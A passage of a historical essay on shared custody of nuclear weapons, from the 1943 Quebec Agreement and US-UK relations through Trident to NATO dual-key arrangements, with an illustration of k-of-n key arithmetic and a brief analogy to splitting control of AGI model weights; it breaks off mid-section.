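# Shared custody of nuclear weapons, fissile material and joint projects, and what carries over to AGI

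## What it means to share custody

In shared custody, two or more parties, usually governments, divide control over something that none of them wants another to control alone. States have done this with atomic bombs since 1943, and later with uranium and plutonium, communications satellites and large laboratories. More recently, several writers have proposed the same arrangements as models for controlling very advanced artificial intelligence. In the nuclear literature, "custody" has the narrower meaning of physically possessing and guarding an asset, as distinct from owning it or having the right to use it.

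In April 1962 a team of American officials toured bases where NATO air forces and armies kept American nuclear weapons ready for use. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), an account by one of the team's two State Department observers, describes fighter-bombers on a German air base that could take off within fifteen minutes, each with an American bomb attached. Beside each aircraft stood an American custodian with a pistol and, close by, a German guard with a machine pistol. The officers who briefed the team stressed that the custodians were not "guards", and the American could use his pistol only to defend his life or at the request of the German air force. Germans manned the gate and let the inspectors in only because German superiors had cleared the visit the day before. A painted circle around each aircraft marked a zone that nobody could enter alone, so the German was also there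 to watch the American.

### Four rights over one bomb

The United States owned the bomb. Ownership settles who may withdraw, replace or scrap a weapon, but the owner need not possess it. Ownership and possession were separate issues inside the American government long before any bomb reached Germany. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made every American atomic weapon the property of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces spent years asking to hold the weapons themselves. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) records that General Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee between the two sides, argued in November 1947 that the services could be ready at all times only with "actual custody of the completed weapons". The services added that they could not rely on weapons they had no experience of handling. David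 Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, was unpersuaded. He replied that the Commission held custody under an executive order and that any change would need the president's authorisation. By April 1948 the two sides had a stopgap procedure under which the Commission kept the bombs in peacetime and would transfer them to the services in an emergency. The Department of Defense did not gain full custody of the weapons at the services' storage sites until 1959.

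It is harder to say who had possession of the bomb on the German base. On paper, the American custodian had it until an order came to release it to the Germans. American officials wrote in 1958 that possession required control of access tight enough that nobody could get at a weapon without an act of force. The State Department observer on the same tour remarked that, at the missile sites, the act of force now seemed to need to be no more than a technical assault without battery, meaning a threat without physical contact. The custodian on the German base was alone, with a pistol for his own protection, inside a fence that someone else guarded, so his possession of the bomb was rather weak.

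Technical knowledge was the right that the Americans defended best. They made the last adjustment to a bomb behind a screen, and German guards looked away while crews attached and detached the weapons. American instructors could pass on secret data only for a fixed period, often ninety days. If they later saw an allied crew mishandling a weapon, they could tell the crew to stop but could not explain the mistake until Washington renewed the authorisation. The observer concluded that the air force's arrangements protected information about the weapons better than they prevented unauthorised use, although unauthorised use would have been far worse. Restricting knowledge can still help prevent unauthorised use. Only a specialised American staff at NATO headquarters could calculate targets for the Jupiter, a medium-range missile on allied soil, so a crew that seized one probably could not have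 aimed it at a new target.

*Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) describes the arrangement that NATO adopted in December 1957. Only the American president could order a launch, though in wartime he could delegate that authority to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander. Once the United States released the weapons, NATO would control them.

The pilot in the cockpit had physical control of the weapon, though not the legal authority to use it. "Allied forces could easily help themselves to the mated weapons", the observer wrote, meaning weapons already attached to their aircraft or missiles. He found no effective American plan to prevent this. A year earlier, members of Congress who had visited more than fifteen sites in eight countries had reached much the same view. In a letter to President Kennedy, they called the custody system "fictional" (Joint Committee on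 Atomic Energy, 1961).

### A veto and the power to use

A party with a veto can stop use, and a party with the power to use can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. People often blur the two by calling both "control", sometimes deliberately. In the summer of 2023, Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, claimed both powers over the Russian warheads that Moscow said it was moving to his country. He said that if Belarus did not want something, it would not happen, and on another occasion that "these are our weapons and we will use them". Kristensen and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch on its own. They leave open how much influence Belarus has over the deployment, so his claim to a veto is at least the more plausible of the two.

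In a dual-key arrangement, two governments must each act before anyone can use the weapon, so either can block its use. That veto covers only weapons that need both governments. In 2023, for example, the United States kept bombs at two Italian air bases, Ghedi for delivery by Italian aircraft and Aviano for delivery by American ones. If Italian pilots refused to fly, the Ghedi bombs would stay where they were unless the Americans collected them, but the refusal would not affect the Aviano bombs. A country with thousands of other weapons therefore gives up little by giving a partner a key.

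The United States offered allies only consultation over the rest of its arsenal, which is weaker than a veto because the party that asks may disregard the answer. American officials held that no president would allow an ally a veto over American nuclear use. They preferred loose understandings even with Britain, the closest ally, to preserve "freedom of action", a phrase found in declassified records at the National Security Archive. A 1965 agreement extended British consultation rights to nuclear depth charges stored in the United Kingdom for a Dutch unit, and the two governments hid the understanding behind it from the Dutch.

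Sharing a veto over nuclear weapons is usually less dangerous than sharing the power to use them. At worst, a mistaken veto usually keeps a weapon on the ground when it should have been launched, while a mistaken use can start a nuclear war that involves all the partners. Giving another partner the power to use the weapon also adds a way for things to go wrong, whereas giving it a veto removes one. The argument is much weaker when the shared weapon is the only one the partners have, because one reluctant government could then leave the others without a weapon they can use.

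A veto on paper also needs a physical means of enforcing it. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who inspected such bases, liked to tell how he asked a young American sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. In Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, the sentry says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb. In Gizmodo's version, the sentry does not know. Agnew was recalling this many years later, so the dialogue may be inexact, but the advice was sound because another pilot could still use an undamaged bomb. The State Department observer likewise called it vital that Americans be able to destroy the weapons quickly, alone and without attracting notice.

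### Always and never

Every extra veto makes a weapon more likely to fail when its owner legitimately orders its use. The standard name for this problem is the "always/never" dilemma, which War on the Rocks credits to the political scientist Peter Feaver. A nuclear weapon should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise.

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explained to a Senate committee why planners have not simply put "never" first, despite what a detonation does. If an adversary believes that a first strike could leave the arsenal unusable, it has a reason to strike first and early in a crisis. A weapon that fails safe is welcome, but one that can be made to "fail impotent" may help bring on the war it was meant to deter. A single accidental or unauthorised detonation, however, could start an escalation that nobody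 can stop. Measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. For instance, giving lower commanders advance authority to fire keeps the arsenal usable after a strike on the capital, but makes it more likely that a confused officer fires without cause.

The military side of this argument has usually worried about "always", the requirement that weapons work when ordered. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, notes that American officers opposed coded locks partly because they feared the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The Department of Defense's 1978 history states plainly that quick reaction and protection against inadvertent launch are not compatible. Feaver treats the conflict as something to manage, with a balance that shifts as technology and adversaries change. He adds that the more tightly senior commanders restrict their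 subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to find work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about. An additional key can therefore reduce reliability and, if crews quietly learn to do without it, add less safety than it appears to.

### The arithmetic of keys

To illustrate the size of the tradeoff, suppose that on a given occasion each keyholder has a 1% chance of acting wrongly and a 5% chance of failing to act when needed. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

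With one key, the system has the same rates of wrongful use and failure as the person holding it, 1% and 5%. If two people must both turn a key, wrongful use requires both to act wrongly, so its probability falls a hundredfold to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But the system now works only if both do their part, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the failure rate nearly doubles to 9.75%.

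A third keyholder can repair most of that damage if any two of the three can act. This is called threshold control, or "k of n", because any k of the n holders can act together and fewer than k cannot. Wrongful use now requires at least two of the three to act wrongly, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Failure requires at least two to be absent, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. In general, wrongful use occurs when at least k of the n holders act wrongly, and failure occurs when at least n − k + 1 of them do not act.

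| Keys needed | Wrongful use | Failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, one key | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | about 0.03% | about 0.7% |
| Three of five | about 0.001% | about 0.12% |

Requiring two of three keys is better than relying on a single key on both counts, but it turns part of the dilemma into a political problem. In a k-of-n scheme, where any k of the n keyholders can authorize use, a holder has a veto only if k equals n and can use the weapon alone only if k equals one. In a two-of-three scheme no government has either power. Each must accept that the other two can act over its objection, which is a lot to ask of the state that built the bomb.

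The small percentages are also for a single occasion, and the risk grows with repetition. Over a hundred occasions, the chance of at least one wrongful use is 63% with one key and about 1% when two of two keys are required.

All of this assumes that the keyholders err independently, which is the weakest part of the model. Two officers under the same commander may both obey the same unlawful order. A false warning of attack can reach every keyholder at once and give them all the same reason to turn their keys. Suppose that a tenth of each holder's wrongful acts come from a shared cause that makes all the holders act wrongly together. Each person still acts wrongly 1% of the time, but wrongful use under two of two rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and under two of three it is about 0.12%. Requiring more keys barely lowers the risk further, because the shared cause alone contributes 0.1%. If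 the holders always err together, any number of keys gives the same 1% and 5% as one key.

This is why it helps to have keyholders from different countries, who answer to different governments and do not all believe the same reports. The observer in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* saw some value in this and suggested swapping guards among the allies, so that no country's force would be guarding its own aircraft. But with different governments involved, the 1% and 5% error rates would not stay constant. The observer thought the main danger was that an ally would deliberately seize or use a weapon in an East-West crisis, when the allies might disagree about what to do. The same disagreement could lead a partner to withhold its key, so both error rates would be highest when the weapon mattered most.

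### From bombs to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. No definition is generally accepted, and this one is demanding. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. In the German air base example, the weights correspond roughly to the bomb and the computers to the aircraft. Engineers can split the cryptographic key that unlocks the weights among several holders in a k-of-n arrangement.

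The history begins with the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent, and extends to the Trident missiles that British submarines carry today. Between 1954 and 1962 the United States stationed dual-key weapons with its NATO allies. In 1962 it began fitting weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, so that control depended less on a lone custodian. From 1960 the allies debated a Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet with mixed crews. They dropped the plan in the mid-1960s and in December 1966 set up a Nuclear Planning Group for consultation instead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the sharing arrangement that has continued since 1968 covered about 100 American bombs in five countries in 2023.

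The joint civilian bodies include Euratom, which six European states founded in 1957. It formally owns fissile material that its members' companies hold and use. Twelve European states set up CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Seven parties signed the agreement for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, in 2006. Intelsat, an international consortium with weighted voting, ran communications satellites from 1964 until it became a private company in 2001.

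## Britain and the United States, from the Quebec Agreement to Trident

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of their American colleagues in working out that an atomic bomb was feasible, but they lost that lead within a year. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Winston Churchill that the early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade it for a merger while it still could. By then American officials had decided they could manage without British help, and they soon stopped sharing information on plutonium, bomb design and much else. British planners concluded that a bomb of their own would probably come too late for the war in Europe. Churchill therefore went back to Franklin Roosevelt, and the two men signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

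### The terms of 1943

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". Neither would pass information about it to anyone else unless both agreed. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

In return, Britain regained partial access to the project. The two countries would share all scientific research, but would decide case by case what to share about the design and operation of large plants, where most of the American money was going. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, had to approve those arrangements. It also allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. The text contains no voting rule, end date or remedy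 if one side ignored the consent clause.

The clause formally bound both countries equally, but only the United States was going to have a bomb any time soon, so in practice Britain gained a veto and the Americans gained nothing comparable. Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, later explained that the British had wanted the clause partly because they feared reprisals against their own cities if the Americans used a bomb in Europe. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, was uneasy about it, and Congress did not know the agreement existed.

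### Britain gives its consent

The two governments used the procedure once. At the end of April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative in Washington, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb against Japan. Churchill and Anderson discussed the form of the consent, and Churchill initialled the text on 1 July. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Wilson reported his government's agreement at the Pentagon three days later. The committee noted this and then discussed what the two governments would disclose about the weapon, including what President Truman might tell Stalin. The consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

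Historians disagree about how much Britain's approval of the bomb's use against Japan meant. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) describes two established views. The official British historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British knew their opinion hardly counted and rubber-stamped an American decision. Others, including Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union after the war, and that supporting its use against Japan helped keep Britain in the project.

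Hymans objects that both accounts treat "Britain" as a single actor. Anderson was deeply concerned about the bomb's use. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, expected the Americans to make some proposal about a future arms race before they dropped the bomb. None of these views reached a body that could have changed the answer. Churchill refused to brief the Cabinet or the chiefs of staff fully, and he scrawled "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's pleas to do so. According to *The Nuclear Certificate*, no Cabinet committee had any part in nuclear decisions until Clement Attlee became prime minister. Attlee took office less than two weeks before Hiroshima and, by his own account, had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

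Hymans argues convincingly that the British veto was also weak on the British side, because one man held it and he was among the bomb's keenest supporters. Nobody knows whether the Americans would have obeyed a refusal, but they had the bombs, the aircraft and the island the aircraft flew from.

### How the clause ended

After Japan surrendered, the partners could not agree on how much of the wartime bargain still applied. Roosevelt and Churchill had tried to settle this in a memorandum they signed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. It promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after the war unless both countries agreed to stop. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the American officials responsible for atomic policy had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

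In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a statement promising "full and effective cooperation". Their negotiators also agreed to replace the requirement for consent before use with one for consultation, but they never finished the agreement that would have made the change. Arneson's State Department history of the dispute, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes what went wrong. The American members of the committee pointed out that the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register any revised agreement, which would have made it public just as talks on international control were starting. Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium. The Americans doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee argued that Britain had given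 up its own work during the war and was owed the results. Truman replied that he had never understood "full and effective cooperation" to include the design of plants.

Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act. The act barred officials from giving restricted atomic information to any foreign country, and British scientists lost access even to papers they had written. It did not repeal the consent clause, but it ended the technical exchange that had made the agreement worth having for Britain. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb.

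Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of the clause in May 1947, and its members were furious. That November two of them, Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, discussed it with Lovett and Secretary of Defense Forrestal. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* lists scrapping the clause as Lovett's first aim and getting hold of Britain's uranium as his second. Vandenberg asked whether strategic materials could be part of what the United States received in return for aid under the Marshall Plan, its programme for rebuilding Europe. A note added to the memorandum records that he would feel "constrained to propose conditions" on aid to England if Lovett failed.

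Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, asked George Marshall to explain to the British foreign secretary that the talks were urgent, because otherwise the dispute would come up in the congressional debate on European recovery. The negotiators finished on 7 January 1948. They called the result a *modus vivendi* and recorded it as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee so that it would not need a Senate vote.

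Two weeks later Lovett told the Joint Committee that all the "embarrassing political provisions" were gone. The ore had been harder to negotiate, according to Lovett (1948), *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. Britain had about 3,200 tons of uranium, and its delegates arrived with instructions not to ship any of it. They went home midway through the talks to consult and came back ready to give up most of it. The United States would also receive all the ore the Belgian Congo produced for the next two years. In return, Britain got a limited exchange of technical information, which Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor". Arneson later conceded that the Americans had applied even this more restrictively than the British would have liked.

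### Why the veto lasted under five years

The clause was in force for about four years and five months, and Britain's lack of any physical hold over the bombs explains much of why it ended so soon. Britain was in a stronger position on uranium. From July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, and the British half was kept in Britain. American bomb production needed that half, so Washington had to negotiate for it with a reluctant Cabinet, and Lovett called raw materials the heart of the talks. Britain could not withhold a bomb, a bomber or a crew, so it had little to bargain with when the Americans asked it to give up the veto. Possessing the ore improved its bargaining position, but Britain still needed American money, and it gave up most of the uranium as well.

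The clause also ended sooner because it was secret. Congress had never debated Roosevelt's promise, and legislators felt no obligation to honour it when they found out. Because the agreement was informal, Roosevelt could grant the veto without the Senate's consent, and Lovett could later remove it with a committee minute. A treaty would have been harder to discard, although the Senate would very probably have rejected one that gave a foreign government a veto over American weapons.

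Britain agreed to release the United States from its promise when asked, so strictly speaking the United States did not break it. British voters could not judge the bargain, because the text was still secret. Hansard (1951) records a complaint in the House of Commons that Britain had "handed over to America a great national asset" during the war. A month earlier, Truman had refused to let Churchill publish the agreement. Churchill read it to the Commons in 1954, and the government printed it as a command paper, listed as Cmd 9123 in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943).

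### American bases and "joint decision"

Britain kept asking for a say in the use of the bomb. On 30 November 1950, with American troops in retreat in Korea, Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using it. Attlee flew to Washington. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, reports that Truman told Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better.

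His advisers had wanted him to make no commitment that restricted American action, and the next day they began trying to limit the effect of what he had said. In the communiqué they drafted, Truman expressed only his hope that he would never need the bomb and his desire to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the spoken promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

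Britain had a better claim over American air bases on its soil. American bombers had been there since 1948, and everyone understood that the Soviet Union would target the bases in a war. In 1951 Herbert Morrison, the foreign secretary, told the Americans that consultation before any use of the bomb was the principal question between them, according to a record at the Truman Library. He did not get a general promise, but that October the two governments agreed on a narrower formula, which Churchill and Truman published in January 1952. It said that use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time".

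Read literally, this gives Britain a veto over nuclear attacks launched from British territory. It does not cover American bombers flying from Nebraska or missiles on American submarines. The closing phrase lets a president argue that circumstances allowed no time to ask. In 1958 officials agreed on a procedure under which the president and the prime minister would decide personally, and later leaders renewed it. Oliver Wright and Lawrence Eagleburger signed an updated version in May 1983, shortly before American cruise missiles arrived in Britain.

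The understanding did not extend to preparations for war. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including those in Britain, and informed the British government instead of consulting it. In April 1986, the United States asked before its aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya, and Margaret Thatcher agreed. The Libya raid is fair evidence that the United States will ask when it has time, but we can infer little from it about a nuclear crisis, because the raid was conventional and there were days to prepare.

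Britain also usually had no physical means of enforcing a refusal. The exception was the Thor missile, which needed both a British and an American key. The Americans were willing to arrange a dual key for the cruise missiles of 1983 if Britain bought the missiles, but Thatcher's government preferred not to pay and relied on the 1952 wording. American nuclear weapons stayed in Britain from 1954 until about 2007. In 2023, Kristensen and colleagues saw signs that the US Air Force was preparing its old storage site at Lakenheath to receive them again.

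### Back into the American programme

Britain regained access to American weapon designs after it had learned to build bombs without them. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, made the Americans more eager to work with allies. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act the following summer so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own, a condition only Britain met. On 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, called "the Great Prize".

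The agreement allows the two countries to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. It gives neither a say in whether the other uses its weapons. By 1958 Britain had weapons of its own and wanted help making better ones more cheaply, so it cared less about a veto over American use than it had in 1943.

The provision of the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement that permits transfers of materials and equipment, added in 1959, used to expire unless both governments extended it, which in recent decades they did every ten years. In July 2024 they signed an amendment that removed the expiry date, and it took effect before the provision was due to lapse at the end of that year. The two governments no longer have to decide periodically whether to renew it. The amendment does not oblige the United States to supply any particular item, so Britain still needs American agreement each time.

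### Skybolt and Nassau

Britain learned the risks of relying on a supplier soon after 1958. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. Skybolt was expensive and kept failing its tests, and the United States had better missiles on the way. Late in 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, decided to cancel it, largely for budget reasons. He did not need British consent, even though the decision removed Britain's main plan for keeping its bombers useful.

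Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December and got a better deal. The United States would sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles without warheads, and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO but could withdraw it when the government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The British could therefore describe the force as independent, while the Americans could describe it as tied to the alliance. The Nassau agreement also included vague language about a multilateral NATO fleet, to which Britain later proposed an alternative.

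The Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963 turned this into a contract, with a 5% surcharge towards the cost of American research. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. Thatcher's government used the same agreement to buy Polaris's successor, Trident. It chose the C4 version in 1980, then changed to the larger D5 in 1982 because the US Navy was moving to it. If Britain had kept to the C4, it would eventually have been the only country operating that missile and would have had to pay for its upkeep alone. British Trident submarines have been on patrol since 1994.

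### What Trident depends on

| Part of the force | What Britain controls | What it needs from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Rights to missiles from a shared pool; it bought 58 | Manufacture, major servicing and a test range |
| Warheads | Ownership, assembly and maintenance | Design information, the re-entry body and some non-nuclear parts |
| Submarines | Construction, crews and reactors | Launch and fire-control equipment |
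| Targeting | Its own planning staff and choice of targets | Some software and data |
| Firing | The prime minister's order and a British crew | No permission or code, as far as anyone outside government knows |

The shared missile pool is the most unusual feature. Britain's 58 missiles are a share of a stock that also serves the US Navy, not particular missiles set aside for Britain. British submarines collect missiles at Kings Bay, Georgia, then sail to Coulport in Scotland, where British staff fit the warheads. The submarines return the missiles to Kings Bay for major servicing. The United States therefore holds the missiles for part of their lives but has no custody of British warheads.

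Britain makes the warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. Outside analysts think their design is close to the American W76, although the details are secret. Britain builds the submarines at the Barrow-in-Furness shipyard. Rolls-Royce makes their reactors, which descend from an American design of the 1950s.

Once a British submarine is at sea, the Americans have no known way to stop it from firing. The missile steers by its own instruments and a sighting of the stars, so it would still work if Washington switched off satellite navigation. The submarine also has no lock that needs a code from the Americans.

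### Independence of use and of supply

In 2006 the House of Commons Defence Committee distinguished between independence of operation and independence of acquisition. British governments have generally defended the first and accepted the loss of the second, because buying American missiles costs far less than developing their own. France, by contrast, builds its own missiles as well as its own warheads and submarines, and pays more for them.

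Those who call the British force independent point out that only the prime minister can authorise a launch, and that an enemy has to worry about a decision in London as well as one in Washington. The argument is strong for a war that lasts hours or days, because an American refusal to cooperate would not disarm a submarine already on patrol.

Critics look at a longer period. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the British force would probably survive for months rather than years. Dan Plesch, a British academic, has long argued that a force this dependent is not independent at all. He and others expect a prime minister to think about future supplies before defying Washington. That influence is hard to measure, but it would probably matter a good deal in peacetime and very little in the situation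 the force exists for, when a government believes the country is about to be destroyed.

The two countries' positions have roughly reversed since 1943. Britain then had a written veto over the use of the bomb but no power to use one itself. It can now fire its own weapons without American consent, but the United States could slowly end the British force by refusing to maintain it. Refusing would also harm the United States, which would lose a nuclear ally and a partner in several programmes, but it could keep its own force without British help.

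The dependence will last for decades. In 2026 four Vanguard-class submarines still carry the British force. The Dreadnought class, due to replace them in the early 2030s, has a missile compartment that the two navies designed together. Under its plan to buy F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, Britain would also rely on American bombs that only the president can release. Britain is developing a new warhead, Astraea, in parallel with the American W93, and the two will share some non-nuclear technology. In 2020 the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, wrote to members of Congress asking them to approve funding for the W93.

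## Dual-key weapons in NATO, 1954 to 1962

The first American atomic weapons arrived in Europe in September 1954, according to Artini (2017). NATO had chosen to rely on them because its members could not match the Soviet army. Late in 1954 the United States decided to make them available to allied forces, and in 1956 NATO told its Supreme Allied Commander to count on using them from the start of a war. The allies therefore needed nuclear weapons to carry out NATO's plans, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which had replaced the McMahon Act, barred foreign governments from possessing American ones.

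In July 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles disclosed that the United States was studying whether to transfer custody of the European stockpile to NATO. That December, NATO leaders adopted a more cautious plan. Americans would keep custody of the warheads, while the allies would build the storage sites, guard them from outside and house the American custodians. The West German and Italian governments raised no objection and did not ask when or how the weapons might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, although Italy did ask later.

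### What the agreements covered

| Document | What it covered | Who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for cooperation | Secret information and non-nuclear parts | Both governments; Congress had sixty days to block it |
| Stockpile agreement | Storage, custody, guarding, costs and release | Diplomats, by exchange of notes |
| Technical arrangement | Working rules for each type of weapon | The two countries' armed services |
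| "Consent" agreement (Italy) | Joint decision on use; information on numbers | Diplomats, by exchange of notes |

The U.S. Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962) contains the full Italian texts, dated 13 January 1962. Under the stockpile agreement, the Supreme Allied Commander chose the storage sites together with both countries' military authorities. Italy supplied the land and communications, protected the weapons from outside attack and transported them within the country. The Americans did all the maintenance and assembly and kept custody even while Italian forces moved the weapons.

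The Italian agreement's only sentence on release states that Italian forces would use the weapons under the Supreme Allied Commander's procedures once "appropriate authority" had released them. The agreement does not name that authority or oblige the United States to release anything. The German agreement used the same language. An ally could therefore buy the aircraft, train the pilots and build the storage site without any promise of receiving a bomb in a war. In February 1961 J. H. Pender, a State Department lawyer, had reviewed the stockpile agreements the United States was making with its allies and pointed out that they also left open how the Americans would exercise custody.

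In return, Italy's second agreement gave it a veto on paper. The two governments would decide to use the weapons stored in Italy "only in agreement" with each other. They would give that agreement in the light of the circumstances at the time and with regard to their duty under the North Atlantic Treaty to defend each other. Churchill and Truman had published nearly the same phrase about circumstances in 1952, when describing the arrangement for the British bases. Italy also wanted to know how many weapons it was hosting. Reinhardt, the American ambassador, had cabled from Rome in September that the Supreme Allied Commander, General Lauris Norstad, was willing to accept a consent agreement and a formula giving the "order of magnitude". The final text left the details to the two countries' military authorities.

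### From storage to launch

For slower weapons, such as the Honest John rocket and the eight-inch howitzer, the procedure was fairly reassuring. The Department of Defense history describes four steps:

1. In peacetime the warhead stayed in storage, apart from the rocket or gun.
2. In an alert, the American commander could allow crews to attach it.
3. The American custodian kept back an essential part, such as the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate.
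4. He inserted the part only after he had received an order to release the weapon and checked that it was genuine.

The Royal Air Force operated Thor, a medium-range missile, from British bases with its American warhead already mounted. Thor was designed to fire quickly, and the Pentagon held that removing a vital part and storing it elsewhere would slow the launch unduly and might make the system less safe. Both governments first had to agree to fire. The crew then prepared the missile, and several steps required the American detachment to know what was happening and take part. The launch needed two keys, one held by the British and one by the Americans.

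Pentagon officials accepted that the two keys amounted to joint control of the missile, but argued that the American's "overriding control" of the launch gave the United States full possession of the warhead. This is hard to accept, because the British key could also stop a launch, and a key that prevents firing does not prevent someone from carrying the warhead away.

The arrangement depended on each side keeping its own key secure. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a 1961 briefing for Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy for President Kennedy. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon weapons official, told Acheson that a visiting congressman had found the American key hanging on the wall of a control room, at a base the memorandum does not identify. An ally that could reach both keys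 could have launched the weapons regardless of the agreement.

A fighter-bomber on alert, like those on the German air base, had no second key. Norstad authorised the squadrons he considered capable to keep two armed aircraft each on fifteen-minute alert. The other bombs stayed in storage, and no aircraft was to fly with a bomb before it was released. If the president authorised use, the order would go to Norstad as NATO's commander. Norstad also commanded the American forces in Europe, and in that role he would have the American custodial units release the bombs to the allied squadrons. The custodian would then let the pilot take off.

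Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described to Acheson one base where the aircraft could take off within five minutes. One American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room, presumably to receive the release order. One American serviceman stood inside the fence with two armed F-84Fs, and four guards stood outside it. Wiesner thought it clear that the pilots could take off with the bombs if they wanted to.

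Under the Thor arrangement, the missile could not fire until an American acted, but on the airfield an American had to act to stop the bomb from leaving, and he might have had only seconds.

### The Holifield report

Chet Holifield, a California congressman, led five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on a tour of the European sites at the end of 1960. The physicist Harold Agnew went with them as a consultant. Their report, which reached Kennedy in February 1961, called for locks to prevent unauthorised use and led to the coded lock. They also wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, American vehicles at the sites so that custodians could remove warheads without the host's help, and training manuals in the allied crews' own languages.

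The subcommittee was especially worried about Jupiter, a missile similar to Thor that the United States was supplying to Italy and Turkey. It considered one Italian base vulnerable to sabotage. It opposed building five sites in Turkey for fifteen missiles and suggested submarine-launched Polaris missiles instead. Its members also doubted the political stability of both countries, which mattered because a new government could inherit a base with American warheads.

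Accidents were a separate danger. Stern told Acheson about a Nike-Hercules air defence battery in which half the missiles had nuclear warheads and half had conventional ones. One missile had launched by mistake, and it happened to be conventional.

The report's harshest criticism concerned the law. When Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958, Pentagon witnesses had assured it that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. In January 1960 Norstad decided to put allied strike forces on alert with complete weapons aboard, and the procedures took effect that July. The subcommittee complained that nobody had told the Joint Committee in time. It also found that the executive branch had made secret arrangements with allies outside the agreements Congress was entitled to review. In two countries, the stockpile agreement had come before the agreement for cooperation.

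The subcommittee wanted the basic rules of custody moved from the technical arrangements into agreements between governments, where Congress could see them. In its letter to Kennedy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for a re-evaluation of NATO's whole role but insisted it did not want to abandon the alliance or ban its tactical nuclear weapons.

### Had the United States lost possession?

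By 1960 there were three answers to this question in Washington, and two of them came from the same committee.

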